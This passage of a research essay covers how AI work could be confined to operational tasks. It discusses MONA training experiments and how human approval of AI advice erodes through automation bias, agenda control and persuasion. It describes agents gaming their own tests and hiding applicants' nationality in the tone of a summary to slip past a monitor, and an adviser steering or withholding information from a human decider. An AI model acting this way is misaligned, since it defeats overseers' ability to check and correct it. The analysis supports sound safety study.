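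The ordinary agents learned the hack, ending up with high scores on their own tests and poor scores on the separate ones. When one problem asked for a function that removes consecutive duplicates from a list, the agent wrote tests that repeatedly checked whether an empty list produced an empty list, then wrote a function that always returned an empty list. MONA agents scored lower on their own tests but did better on the separate ones. The paper shows these scores as curves and doesn't state final values in the text.

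This supports Barak and Edelman's reasoning about their AI programmer, but only for a system whose training treats each step separately. Two linked steps were enough to produce the behavior they had dismissed. The experiment is also artificial in one important respect, because the researchers told Gemini that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. Gemini was already good at such problems, and this gave training room to improve its performance. The researchers acknowledge that the instruction probably affected what the agents explored and learned.

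### Loan decisions and a blocked camera

In another experiment, an agent summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

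MONA agents scored about that much. Ordinary agents did better, although the monitor almost never caught them mentioning nationality. They had learned to convey it through the tone of the summary instead. For two applicants with identical finances, an ordinary agent wrote a favorable summary for the Welsh one but warned that the English one's margin "needs careful consideration". When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agents' performance fell sharply, but the MONA agents' did not.

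The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's effect, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still hid it. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to show bias openly. The case for MONA doesn't depend on what caused the hiding, since the hidden signal was useful only because the later decision earned reward.

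The third environment, Camera Dropbox, allowed longer sequences of actions. An agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera then sees the box and ends the episode. The agent can instead block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole for twice the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the released data from the neural-network version. The ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never hacked and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate the contrast, because one of the three ordinary training runs in the original work never learned to hack.

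Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and it unlearned the hack. This is evidence that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't only keep an agent from discovering the hack. In another version of the environment, they varied the horizon and the number of boxes needed to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before agents learned it. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a limited horizon protects people only while gaining influence takes longer than the horizon. Outside a toy environment, developers won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

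Even knowing how many steps ahead an agent looks does not guarantee that it will avoid long reward hacks. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, while another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. A short-sighted agent can therefore carry out a long reward hack by accident if the first steps happen to be rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for such hacks.

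### When the overseer cannot judge a step

The overseer doesn't have to recognize a hack for MONA to work. David Lindner, one of the method's designers, explained on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025) that an overseer who sees a strange action may find no reason to rate it above a normal one. If the strange action gets a lower rating, training doesn't encourage it.

The same caution excludes good ideas that people can't follow. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would struggle to produce such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They show that MONA can still outperform its overseer in a limited way. If approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each possible action, the trained system earns at least as much reward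 as a perfect imitation of that expert. It can improve on the expert's choice at each step, but it depends on the expert's view of what comes next.

A more serious problem is that MONA does nothing to prevent a hack that fits within one step and looks good to the overseer. In the test-writing experiment, the agent could have read the expected answers in its own tests and written code that simply returned them. MONA's designers propose making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate, but they admit this may be a severe constraint for systems far more capable than people. If the booking company's engineers approve whole software releases at once, much can go wrong within a single step.

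The method no longer works if the overseer waits to see how an action turns out before approving it, as an unsure overseer might want to do. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to decide on approval, listed here from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer decides on approval | What this allows |
|---|---|
| Predict how they would finish the task themselves after this action | Only plans the overseer could carry out |
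| Predict how useful the action will be if the AI system continues | Plans the overseer can understand |
| Ask a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the forecaster expects to pay off but doesn't report as hacks |
| Finish the task themselves in a simulator and use the result | Hacks that the overseer completes without realizing it |
| Let the AI system finish in a simulator and use the result | Almost any hack that works in the simulator |
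| Let the AI system finish in reality and use the result | The same hacks as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Researchers tested a version of the fourth approach on loan applications. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the outcome of that decision determined how much approval the agent received for the summary. The agent soon learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone again, because the frozen copy responded to the tone.

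The original Camera Dropbox experiment derived approval from a policy that already did the task perfectly, which no real overseer could supply. Heath replaced that policy with two simple classifiers, one trained to predict intended behavior and the other to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best run produced no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

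This is weak evidence that learned overseers are safe, because an agent that nearly always fails has little opportunity to hack. Heath's runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most configurations had only one run. Longer training might restore the agent's ability or bring back the hacking. The result does show that MONA's near-perfect score in this environment depended on an unusually good overseer.

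### Long tasks in current training

Barak and Edelman wrote in their essay that reinforcement learning had seen "very limited success outside specific realms such as games". Developers still train language models to predict the next token, so claim 5 holds for that stage. But they now often add a stage of reinforcement learning on many-step tasks, a trend Farquhar and colleagues had already noted in January 2025.

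The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that use software tools over long tasks and are sometimes rewarded only for the final outcome. This is nearly the opposite of MONA, because every earlier action gets its credit from the end result. The survey links this kind of training to agents that call a tool because the procedure requires it and then ignore the output, or that learn to satisfy an automatic checker without doing the work. It lists MONA among the possible remedies. It is difficult to establish how long the training tasks are for the largest commercial models, because companies treat such details as proprietary. Even Farquhar and colleagues withheld parts of their training procedure for that reason.

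Longer tasks may make reward hacking worse. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that an agent could exploit its reward through a series of intermediate actions rather than a single shortcut. The paper leaves this for future work, so it is still only a reasonable conjecture.

Changing how training assigns credit may not be enough either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models in small environments designed for safety research, without training them on those tasks. The models still earned high visible rewards while doing poorly on hidden safety objectives. MONA can keep new training from rewarding a multi-step hack, but a general model may have already learned to hack before that training starts. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that if developers give a model a "character"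 by other means, it may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

Companies also have little immediate reason to adopt MONA. Its designers advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, because people could still find and fix most reward hacks and the method might reduce performance. They recommended more monitoring first, and expected MONA to become necessary once systems could hide their hacks or prevent people from correcting them. A company adopting it then would have to accept lower measured performance. In the test-writing experiment, a company comparing the agents only by their training scores would have chosen the ordinary ones, even though the MONA agents wrote better code.

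## Why operational and strategic decisions are hard to separate

Training an AI system to look only one step ahead doesn't determine which steps it may take on its own. A task restriction needs a rule for that, which people must be able to apply before a decision takes effect, perhaps many times a day. The usual definitions of operational and strategic decisions combine several properties that often occur together but don't have to.

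### Four tests that disagree

Decisions can be sorted by how long their effects last, how soon their results can be checked, whether they can be undone, or how many other choices they guide. Chin and colleagues define their levels mainly by time span and by how easily a decision can be proved wrong. The economist Eric Van den Steen built a theory around how decisions guide other choices, and *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) extends that theory to a hypothetical AI strategist.

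As Gans explains, Van den Steen treats a strategy as the smallest set of choices a company must settle to guide all its other choices well. A decision is strategic if the right answer isn't obvious in advance (an obvious choice gives nobody any guidance), other people can rely on the company to carry it out, and it interacts strongly with other decisions. Strategy is more valuable when decisions are irreversible, but a decision doesn't have to be irreversible to be strategic.

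In the model, the revenue from decision *k* is

R_k = α_k × (1 if the choice is right in itself, otherwise 0) + the sum, over every other decision *l*, of γ_kl × (1 if choices *k* and *l* fit together, otherwise 0)

Here α_k is the value of getting the decision right on its own, and γ_kl is the value of its fit with decision *l*. Suppose a bug creates duplicate patient records, and the booking company's AI system fixes it by using phone numbers to identify patients. A test shows that the duplicates are gone, which is worth 1 point. But later decisions about reminders, billing, search and links to medical records will all have to fit that choice. If there are 20 such decisions, with each fit worth 1 point, the test covers only 1 of the 21 points. The problem may not appear until years later, when the company tries to sell to a children's hospital and finds that three siblings share their mother's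 number.

The table applies the four tests to that decision and three other borderline ones.

| Decision | How long the effects last | When someone can check it | Whether the company can undo it | Other choices it guides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify patients by phone number | Years | Partly at once, by a test | Yes, at a rising cost | Many |
| Delete the records of clinics that have left | Permanently | Within seconds | Not without a backup | Few |
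| Sign a five-year contract for sending text messages | Five years | Every month, from bills and delivery rates | Only by paying a penalty | Few |
| When servers run short, serve the best-paying customers first | Minutes each time | Within minutes | Yes | Many, over time |

No decision in the table gets the same result from all four tests. If the company reserved for people every decision that at least one test classified as strategic, people would have to handle almost every lasting change to the code. If it reserved only decisions that all four tests classified as strategic, the AI system could make every decision in the table.

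Counting the later choices a decision guides is the best of these tests for identifying strategy. It identifies the phone number and the server rule, which shape what the company becomes, and excludes the text-message contract, which doesn't. It is also the hardest test to apply, because someone has to foresee which later choices will depend on the decision. The answer also depends on what the company has already decided. If it has committed to serving hospitals, engineers will know that phone numbers won't work. If it hasn't, the bug fix may weigh against serving hospitals before anyone has discussed the possibility.

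Van den Steen's condition about reliability normally ties strategy to authority. Employees believe a chief executive's announcement more readily than a consultant's, because the chief executive controls the decisions that follow. Software weakens that tie, because once an engineer has accepted the bug fix, everyone else has to build on it, however little authority its author had.

### The same decision at two levels

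Chin and colleagues argue that the level of a decision is often subjective. In their example, hiring one driver and loading one truck are operational decisions for a delivery company, but taking the job may be a tactical or even strategic decision for the driver. The level can also change with circumstances. Finding food is normally an operational goal, but it becomes strategic in a crisis.

A company could classify decisions from its own management's point of view. This makes the rule usable but ignores what is at stake for other people. Choosing which clinics move to the new version first is a tactical decision for the booking company, but a two-doctor clinic might go out of business if it can't take bookings for a week. A decision's level can also change when the point of view stays the same. Adding two servers is routine until the company is a month away from running out of cash. Someone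 has to reclassify decisions when conditions change, and doing so is itself a meta-level decision.

The effects of operational decisions can also build up across companies. Suppose thousands of firms use the same AI model to write code, and it usually picks the same payment library. Each choice is operational for the individual firm, but together the choices may determine which library becomes the industry standard. No single firm's task restriction covers that outcome.

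### Strategy without a strategist

Small decisions can add up in the same way inside one company. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg centered his research on this in the 1970s. *Patterns in Strategy Formation* defines strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions" instead of a plan made in advance, so that researchers can compare what leaders intended with what their organization did. One study it reviews covers four decades at Volkswagen. Mintzberg (1979) called patterns that form without intentions or despite them *emergent strategies*, and thought that almost all strategies were at least partly emergent.

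Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, placed real strategies on a range from deliberate to emergent. One of their types is the "umbrella" strategy, in which leaders set broad limits and let others decide within them. A company that restricts AI to operational tasks would work much like this. On Mintzberg's definition, it could reserve every strategic decision for people and still end up with a strategy that none of them chose.

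The political scientist Michael Lipsky described a similar process in public services in his 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*. Police officers, teachers and welfare workers have discretion over individual cases but too many cases to handle properly, so they develop routines to cope. Lipsky argued that these routines in effect become the policy that the public experiences, whatever the legislature wrote.

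An AI system that answers support requests has the same kind of discretion. If it answers quick questions first, hospitals will wait longest because their questions tend to be long, and the booking company will have a policy of favoring small clinics. Officials at different desks develop different habits, which partly cancel out, but one AI system may apply the same habit to every request, so a pattern could form faster and be more uniform.

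### How Intel left the memory business

The best-documented example of such a drift comes from the chip maker Intel. Burgelman (1996), in *Progress model of strategic business exit*, mapped what managers at each level did as the company stopped making DRAM, the memory chips that hold the data a computer is working on. Several accounts together give the sequence:

1. Intel invented DRAM and built its identity on it. A Stanford teaching case by Burgelman, *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's* (1991), records that the firm had historically viewed itself as "the DRAM company".
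2. Memory chips became a commodity. According to Rumelt, in *Intel's Fall From Grace*, Japanese producers ran more automated factories with tighter process control, which gave them fewer defective chips and lower costs. Intel's microprocessors sold in small specialist markets but earned better margins.
3. Intel adopted a rule for sharing out factory capacity, which an interview with Burgelman on Metacast gives as "maximize margin per wafer". A wafer is the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts chips, and the margin is the price minus the manufacturing cost. The product with the highest margin had first claim on capacity.
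4. As memory margins fell, managers following the rule shifted wafers to other products. Burgelman noted that the factories were at first fairly easy to convert, according to *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change*, which re-examines his theory with a computer simulation.
5. At the end of 1984, top management still faced the question of whether to leave DRAM, as Burgelman's case *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (2005) describes. By the time the leaders took it up, memory brought in only 4% of sales, according to the consulting firm Innosight, and lower-level managers had already left the business. Memory research still took a third of the research budget.
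6. In 1985 the leaders decided to leave. Andrew Grove, then Intel's president, recalled that he could hardly get the words out. "Intel equaled memories in all of our minds," he wrote, in a passage that SKMurphy's *Andrew Grove 1936-2016* (2022) reproduces.

Suppose an AI system had allocated the wafers under a strict task restriction. Each reallocation in the fourth step would have counted as operational, because it followed from arithmetic, anyone could check it the same day, and the next month's allocation could reverse it. People would have kept control over the research budget and the formal decision to leave, but both lagged years behind the factories.

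The restriction would also have required people to approve the allocation rule, since choosing what directs an AI system is a meta-level decision. But people at Intel did choose the rule, and it was a sensible choice because a company at the leading edge of design expected high margins. To catch the problem at that stage, a reviewer would have had to realize that if the memory market fell, a rule based on margins could take the company out of the memory business.

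The overall shift can be hard to see from any single step. Suppose, for illustration, that memory starts with 80% of factory capacity, and each month the rule moves a tenth of memory's remaining wafers to other products. No month's change exceeds 8 percentage points, but after 29 months memory has less than 4% of capacity.

Intel drifted toward a better business, so the case doesn't show that unplanned strategy is harmful. *Revisiting the Theory of Intra-Organizational Ecology and Organizational Change* reports Burgelman's own caution that Intel might have been lucky. It also contrasts the margin rule with allocation rules that follow the official strategy, which tend to keep funding the core business after it no longer merits the investment. A task restriction strict enough to hold Intel's factories to its official plan could have kept the company in memory chips for longer. Japanese competition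 might have driven Intel out of memory chips under any rule, so the allocation rule explains the path and timing of its exit better than the exit itself.

The Intel case suggests two risks of automating such work. Burgelman thought an earlier exit would probably have gone worse, because the slow decline kept Intel from changing too fast. An AI system that reallocated capacity every day instead of every month would get through the 29 rounds of the invented example in a month. Automation could also cut off warnings from the field. Intel managers returned from Japan saying they had felt like objects of derision, and Stanford Graduate School of Business (1996) reports Burgelman's view that such warnings usually come from middle managers and sales staff. A company that gives those people's work to AI may no longer hear them.

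### New taxonomies of tasks

Two papers from 2026 try to draw a better line by grading tasks on several properties. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades each task high, medium or low on four properties: how well someone can verify the output, how long and irreversible the chain of actions is, how far people dispute the goal, and how much formal responsibility the decision carries. Typical combinations of these grades form five tiers.

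| Tier | Example | Where human judgment enters |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanically verifiable | Checking a proof | In writing the specification and reviewing the checker |
| Statistically auditable | Sorting online content | In designing the audits of samples |
| Long and open-ended | Running automated operations | At checkpoints and before irreversible actions |
| Goal-generating | Defining a product | In setting and revising the goal, with AI giving analysis and advice |
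| Accountability-terminal | Signing off medical treatment | In the final signature, where the rules require one |

This improves on a single scale because one job can belong to several tiers. A coding agent's work belongs in the mechanically verifiable tier where a compiler can check it, in the auditable tier where tests sample only some of its behavior, and in the long, open-ended tier when it takes many rounds of editing and testing. If the requirements leave goals unsettled, it also belongs in the goal-generating tier. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the grades are qualitative judgments about a particular stage of a task, so two careful reviewers could disagree.

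Their argument about records is more useful than the tiers. If two runs of an AI system leave identical logs but the system departed from its goal in only one of them, no monitor that reads only the logs can get both cases right, and adding more such monitors doesn't help. Their example is a made-up reference in a bibliography, which looks like a real one until someone searches the literature. Intel's wafer records would have looked the same whether its leaders wanted to leave the memory business or had never considered it. Only the leaders could say which was true, which is a reason to consult them even if each allocation was routine.

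Xiang Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, looks for digital tasks that resist automation because of their place in human institutions. He names five features and gives each an example that has that feature alone:

- *Consequential irreversibility*: a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade.
- *Relational irreducibility*, where the difficulty lies in the relations between people: building agreement about a company's culture among its leaders.
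- *Normative open texture*, where a rule doesn't settle its own application: judging whether a project has made "reasonable progress" under a vague grant.
- *Adversarial co-evolution*, where opponents adapt to whatever the system does: catching spam on a hobby forum.
- *Accountability anchoring*, where a named person must answer for the result: signing a simple tax return.

Li's shortest test is whether a decision is hard because information is missing or because people interpret the same information differently. He thinks that AI can help with missing information but that only people can settle what a disputed situation means. By that test, the AI system can forecast demand from hospitals, but people have to decide whether the company exists to serve small clinics.

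Li's grades show how easily such a scheme can miss a danger. He marks high-frequency market-making, in which programs continually quote prices to buy and sell, as having none of the five features. Yet in the same paper he cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $460 million in 45 minutes when a dormant algorithm was reactivated, as a case of irreversibility. That ruinous loss built up from individually routine trades.

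Neither taxonomy grades a task by how many later choices depend on it. The phone-number fix would probably fall in Li and colleagues' mechanically verifiable tier, and none of Xiang Li's features strongly applies to it. Both schemes would help the booking company put safeguards around deletions, signatures and disputed goals, but they would do much less to catch a small technical choice that shapes many later ones.

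### Limits on cumulative effect

An alternative to sorting decisions is to limit how much total change they can produce before a person reviews the direction. In the invented version of the Intel case, a limit of 10 percentage points on any single reallocation would never take effect. A cumulative limit of 25 points would stop the work in the fourth month, with memory still at 58% of capacity. If the count restarted after each approval, work would stop again at 34% and at 10%. Intel's leaders would have had three chances to consider whether they wanted to leave the memory business. They presumably had the sales figures all along, but the allocation rule did not require them to respond.

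Checkpoints at fixed intervals are a related idea, for which Li and colleagues give a formula. If each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier ones were, and people want a stretch of work to be free of errors with probability at least τ, the longest stretch between checks is

L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

With *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, that is 13 steps, so a 100-step job has eight checkpoints. If each checkpoint repairs a faulty stretch 99% of the time, the chance that at least one leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%. A single check at the end would reduce that bound to about 1%, because it can fail only once, but it would come too late to correct anything irreversible.

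The formula accounts for errors, but drift can occur without any. If *p* rises to 0.999, the permitted stretch grows to 692 steps, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. Nearly every reallocation at Intel was correct by the margin rule, so a company that used this rule to measure correctness would have found little reason to check. More capable AI systems widen this gap because they make fewer mistakes and may also carry out more decisions in a day. A limit on total change doesn't loosen as the system becomes more accurate.

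Cumulative limits also have weaknesses. Someone has to choose in advance what to count. A count of factory capacity by product would have exposed Intel's drift, while a report on average margins might have shown only improvement. The count must also cover every AI system that can affect the same thing, or three systems with a limit of 20 points each could together move it 60 points. Tight limits also cause delays, and Li and colleagues list whether intermediate checks are worthwhile as an open question.

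For resources that a company can divide and move back, such as servers, money, factory capacity and staff time, a cumulative limit should work better than a limit on single decisions. Deletions need a limit on each decision instead, because a cumulative limit of ten thousand records still permits the loss of the first ten thousand. Neither limit would stop the phone-number fix, because it is one small change that destroys nothing and adds to no running total. A reviewer can catch it only by asking what the company will later want to build on it, which requires knowing the company's plans as well as its code.

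## When AI advises and people decide

For decisions that everyone recognizes as strategic, most versions of the restriction let AI supply analysis or a recommendation but leave the decision to a person. The person keeps *formal authority*, the right to decide, but *real authority*, the effective power over the outcome, can pass to the AI without any change in the rules.

### Formal and real authority

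The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explained how this happens between a boss and a subordinate. They had company boards and division managers in mind, but their model needs only someone who decides and someone who advises:

1. The two face several possible projects that look alike at the outset. At least one would do serious harm, so picking blindly is worse than doing nothing.
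2. Each investigates. The decider learns what every project would bring with probability E, and the adviser does so with probability *e*.
3. An informed adviser recommends the project that suits the adviser best.
4. An informed decider picks the project that suits the decider best, whatever the adviser recommends. An uninformed decider accepts the recommendation, because it is still better on average than doing nothing.

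The adviser therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)*e*.

| Decider informed (E) | Adviser informed (*e*) | Decider has real authority | Adviser has real authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 10% | 85.5% |

In the remaining cases, neither of them knows enough, and nothing happens. The deciders in the top and bottom rows have the same right to refuse, but the one in the bottom row rarely knows enough to want to refuse.

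A better adviser also gives the decider less reason to investigate. Let B be the decider's gain from the best project, α the share of that gain the decider can expect from the adviser's favorite, and g(E) the cost of investigating. The decider's expected result is

EB + (1 − E)*e*αB − g(E)

Each unit increase in E is therefore worth (1 − α*e*)B. If α is 0.9, that value falls from 0.55B to about 0.15B as *e* rises from 0.5 to 0.95.

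Suppose, for illustration, that investigating costs E²B/2. The decider then does best by setting E to 1 − α*e*. With the weaker adviser, E is 0.55 and the adviser has real authority 22.5% of the time. With the stronger one, E drops to 0.145 and the adviser has real authority 81% of the time. Checking less is the sensible response to better advice, and the decider's expected result rises from 0.60B to 0.87B.

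That improvement depends on α. If the decider believes α is 0.9 when it is really 0.3, the stronger adviser yields only 0.38B, which is worse than the weaker but trustworthy one. A task restriction is supposed to protect people who can't be sure of an AI system's aims. When AI advises on strategy, the restriction protects them only to the extent that they keep checking advice that usually turns out to be good.

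An adviser with aims of its own may also gain by keeping the decider uninformed. In the model, a subordinate benefits from sharing information that makes the boss's investigation easier only if β is greater than *e*, where β is the share of its own benefit that the subordinate keeps when the boss's preferred option is chosen. At *e* = 0.95, even a subordinate who would keep 90% of the benefit does better by staying silent. Human subordinates have careers and comfort to protect. An AI system might have no equivalent, but training that rewarded it whenever people accepted its recommendations could create one.

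Aghion and Tirole also describe a limit on the adviser's power. A decider who can't tell which project is best can still refuse to approve anything until the adviser provides evidence that rules out the harmful ones. This works only if the decider can verify the evidence. The booking company's manager may not be able to judge whether pursuing hospitals is the best plan, but could insist on seeing signed contracts and cash figures that show the plan can't bankrupt the company within a year.

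### Choosing the options

Even a fully informed decider can lose influence to whoever writes the proposals. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modeled the power of someone who controls what goes to a vote when voters can only accept the proposal or keep things as they are.

Suppose the booking company spends 80% of its engineering time on small clinics, and its manager thinks 50% would be ideal. The manager will accept any proposal that is no further from 50 than the present 80 is, which means anything from 20 to 80. Now suppose that the AI adviser's training score rewards revenue from hospitals, so that it scores best if small clinics get nothing. It proposes 20, and the manager accepts. The manager understood the proposal perfectly and ended up as far from the ideal as before, on the other side. (If a tie is not enough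 to persuade the manager, 21 will do.)

A bad status quo gives the adviser more room to steer the decision. If the company already spent 55% of its time on small clinics, the adviser could push that share no lower than 45%. If it spent 100%, the manager would accept even 0%. Managers are most likely to want strategic advice when their company is in trouble, which is also when they would be easiest to steer.

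The adviser's power disappears if the manager can change the proposal from 20 to 50. Some software for AI agents already allows this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of approval in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. One is a plain confirmation. The other, "return of control", lets the person change the details or add context before anything runs. The right to amend helps less with strategic decisions, because the manager may not know that a better option exists. A second adviser with a different bias could propose it, though a second copy of the same AI model probably wouldn't.

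Rosenthal cautions in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model imposes "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. Managers can ask questions, wait or request another plan, so 20 is the most the adviser could get, not a forecast. Annett and Giordano describe a looser version of the same problem in military work in *Losing the Loop* (2026). They argue that once AI ranks the possible courses of action, it shapes how commanders see a situation before they start to deliberate. They say early intelligence and surveillance systems have already narrowed the options people consider, but they give no measurements.

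This is the best argument for the strict rule Chin and colleagues suggest, which lets AI supply analysis but not propose goals. The rule stops an AI system from listing the options, but the system still chooses which facts to report. If it gives a manager ten pages on hospital budgets and one paragraph on small clinics, it has in effect made a recommendation.

### Accepting wrong advice

The decider in Aghion and Tirole's model checks as much as is worthwhile, but real people often check less. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

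Researchers can isolate errors of commission by having people answer first and then showing them advice that contradicts their answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) did this with people from the United States Military Academy at West Point and members of the general public. Participants had to identify something, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong recommendation was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. These rates are fairly low, but participants had to commit to their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer, which an ordinary approval step doesn't require. The experiment also didn't measure errors of omission.

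Effort also affects whether people correct an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they had a favorable view of AI. At many approval steps, people can accept with one click but must explain a refusal and perhaps redo the work.

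Wrong AI advice can mislead professionals too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. It also cites research on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool and then drifted back to their old habits. The judges' drift suggests that people can also ignore a tool, in which case it has little real authority and the company gets little for its money.

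Approving an AI agent's actions all day is harder than the tasks in any of these experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle computer files. Flaws in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions went through automatically, in some cases because users had switched on a setting that approves everything to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt could show a short command to run a setup script but not what the script would do.

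People can also stay busy without reviewing anything. Users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described prompting an agent, approving its actions and asking for repairs while paying attention only to whether the final result seemed to work. Some did this deliberately when the stakes were low, while others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking. Asking whether the result seems to work is at least reasonable for a bug fix, but a strategy can't be judged that way on the day someone approves it.

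*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem gets worse with time, because overseeing AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. Mitchell and colleagues build on Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. A manager who has read AI-written market analyses for five years may no longer be able to write one, or to see what is missing. In the model's terms, E takes more effort each year. Mitchell and colleagues argue this position from earlier research, and much of the evidence they cite on AI agents is still early or self-reported. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognize fatigue, and having people keep doing some of the work themselves.

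Some deference is reasonable all the same. If an adviser is reliably more accurate than the decider, a decider who mixes in their own opinion may only add errors. The philosopher Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, takes this argument seriously but thinks people should treat an AI system's answer as one reason among others. He lists four situations in which they should hold back or reconsider:

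- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- The system shows a bias or keeps repeating an error.
- An equally reliable person or system disagrees.
- The decider knows something the system probably didn't consider.

If an AI system has fixed ten thousand bugs, that record can justify deferring to it about bugs. Strategy nearly always meets the first of Lange's conditions for holding back, because companies make few strategic decisions and the results take years to appear. People who trust a system's operational work can easily come to trust its strategic advice too, even though it has no such record in strategy.

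### When the adviser is persuasive

An adviser that argues well may win approval for a bad plan even from someone who is paying attention. The preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing how well AI systems and skilled people argue, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the main experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group had a neutral chat instead.

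The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved listeners by 8.3 points compared with the neutral chat, and the AI systems moved listeners 4.6 points more than they did. Among listeners who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised more than three times as much for the charity Save the Children as professional canvassers did, measured against the neutral chat.

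The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Accuracy mattered much less, and listeners' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

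These results don't transfer directly to a boardroom. The listeners were paid volunteers with little at stake, and the AI systems were told to persuade, whereas a company would tell its adviser to inform. The AI effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among listeners whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But that offers little protection for a decision made the same afternoon, especially one that is hard to reverse. Knowing the subject helped only somewhat. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed listeners and 7.0 among less-informed ones.

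The test of slower, shorter messages suggests a simple precaution. A company could limit its AI adviser to a one-page memo and leave a day between the memo and the decision. The manager would get less information but would have time to check all of it. The experiments did not involve approving business plans, so we can only guess whether the precaution would improve those decisions.

### Seven approvals at Starbucks Korea

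A Starbucks Korea campaign in May 2026 showed how little a chain of human approvals can contribute. The company declared May 18 "Tank Day" to promote a line of steel tumblers called "SS Tank" (Fortune, 2026). May 18 is the anniversary of the 1980 pro-democracy uprising in Gwangju, which the military government put down with troops and tanks. The slogan, "Thwack it on the table!", recalled the false explanation that police gave in 1987 for the death of a student they had tortured. The parent company, Shinsegae, canceled the campaign within hours and fired the chief executive of Starbucks Korea.

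Inside Retail (2026) gives the sequence of events from Shinsegae's internal investigation. The online sales team settled the name and date on April 15, because weekday sales were stronger and the tumbler had good stock and revenue projections. On May 8 it added the slogan without telling the planning executive or senior management. The team leader, manager, division head and chief executive all signed the proposal. Seven people in total approved the campaign, and according to eNCA's *Starbucks Korea reveals series of mishaps leading to 'Tank Day' campaign*, some of them signed as routine without opening the design file. The company skipped the legal review it had used in the past, and nobody objected at any stage.

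Seven approvals are a strong safeguard if the reviewers work independently. If each catches 30% of faults, together they would catch 92%. But in Aghion and Tirole's model, when several superiors share the benefit of checking, each is tempted to leave it to the others. Overload and urgency also make a superior more likely to accept a proposal unread, and both were present in this case. DZRH reports that the company blamed the lack of proper review on a large volume of weekly promotions, and a Shinsegae executive said that speed had taken priority.

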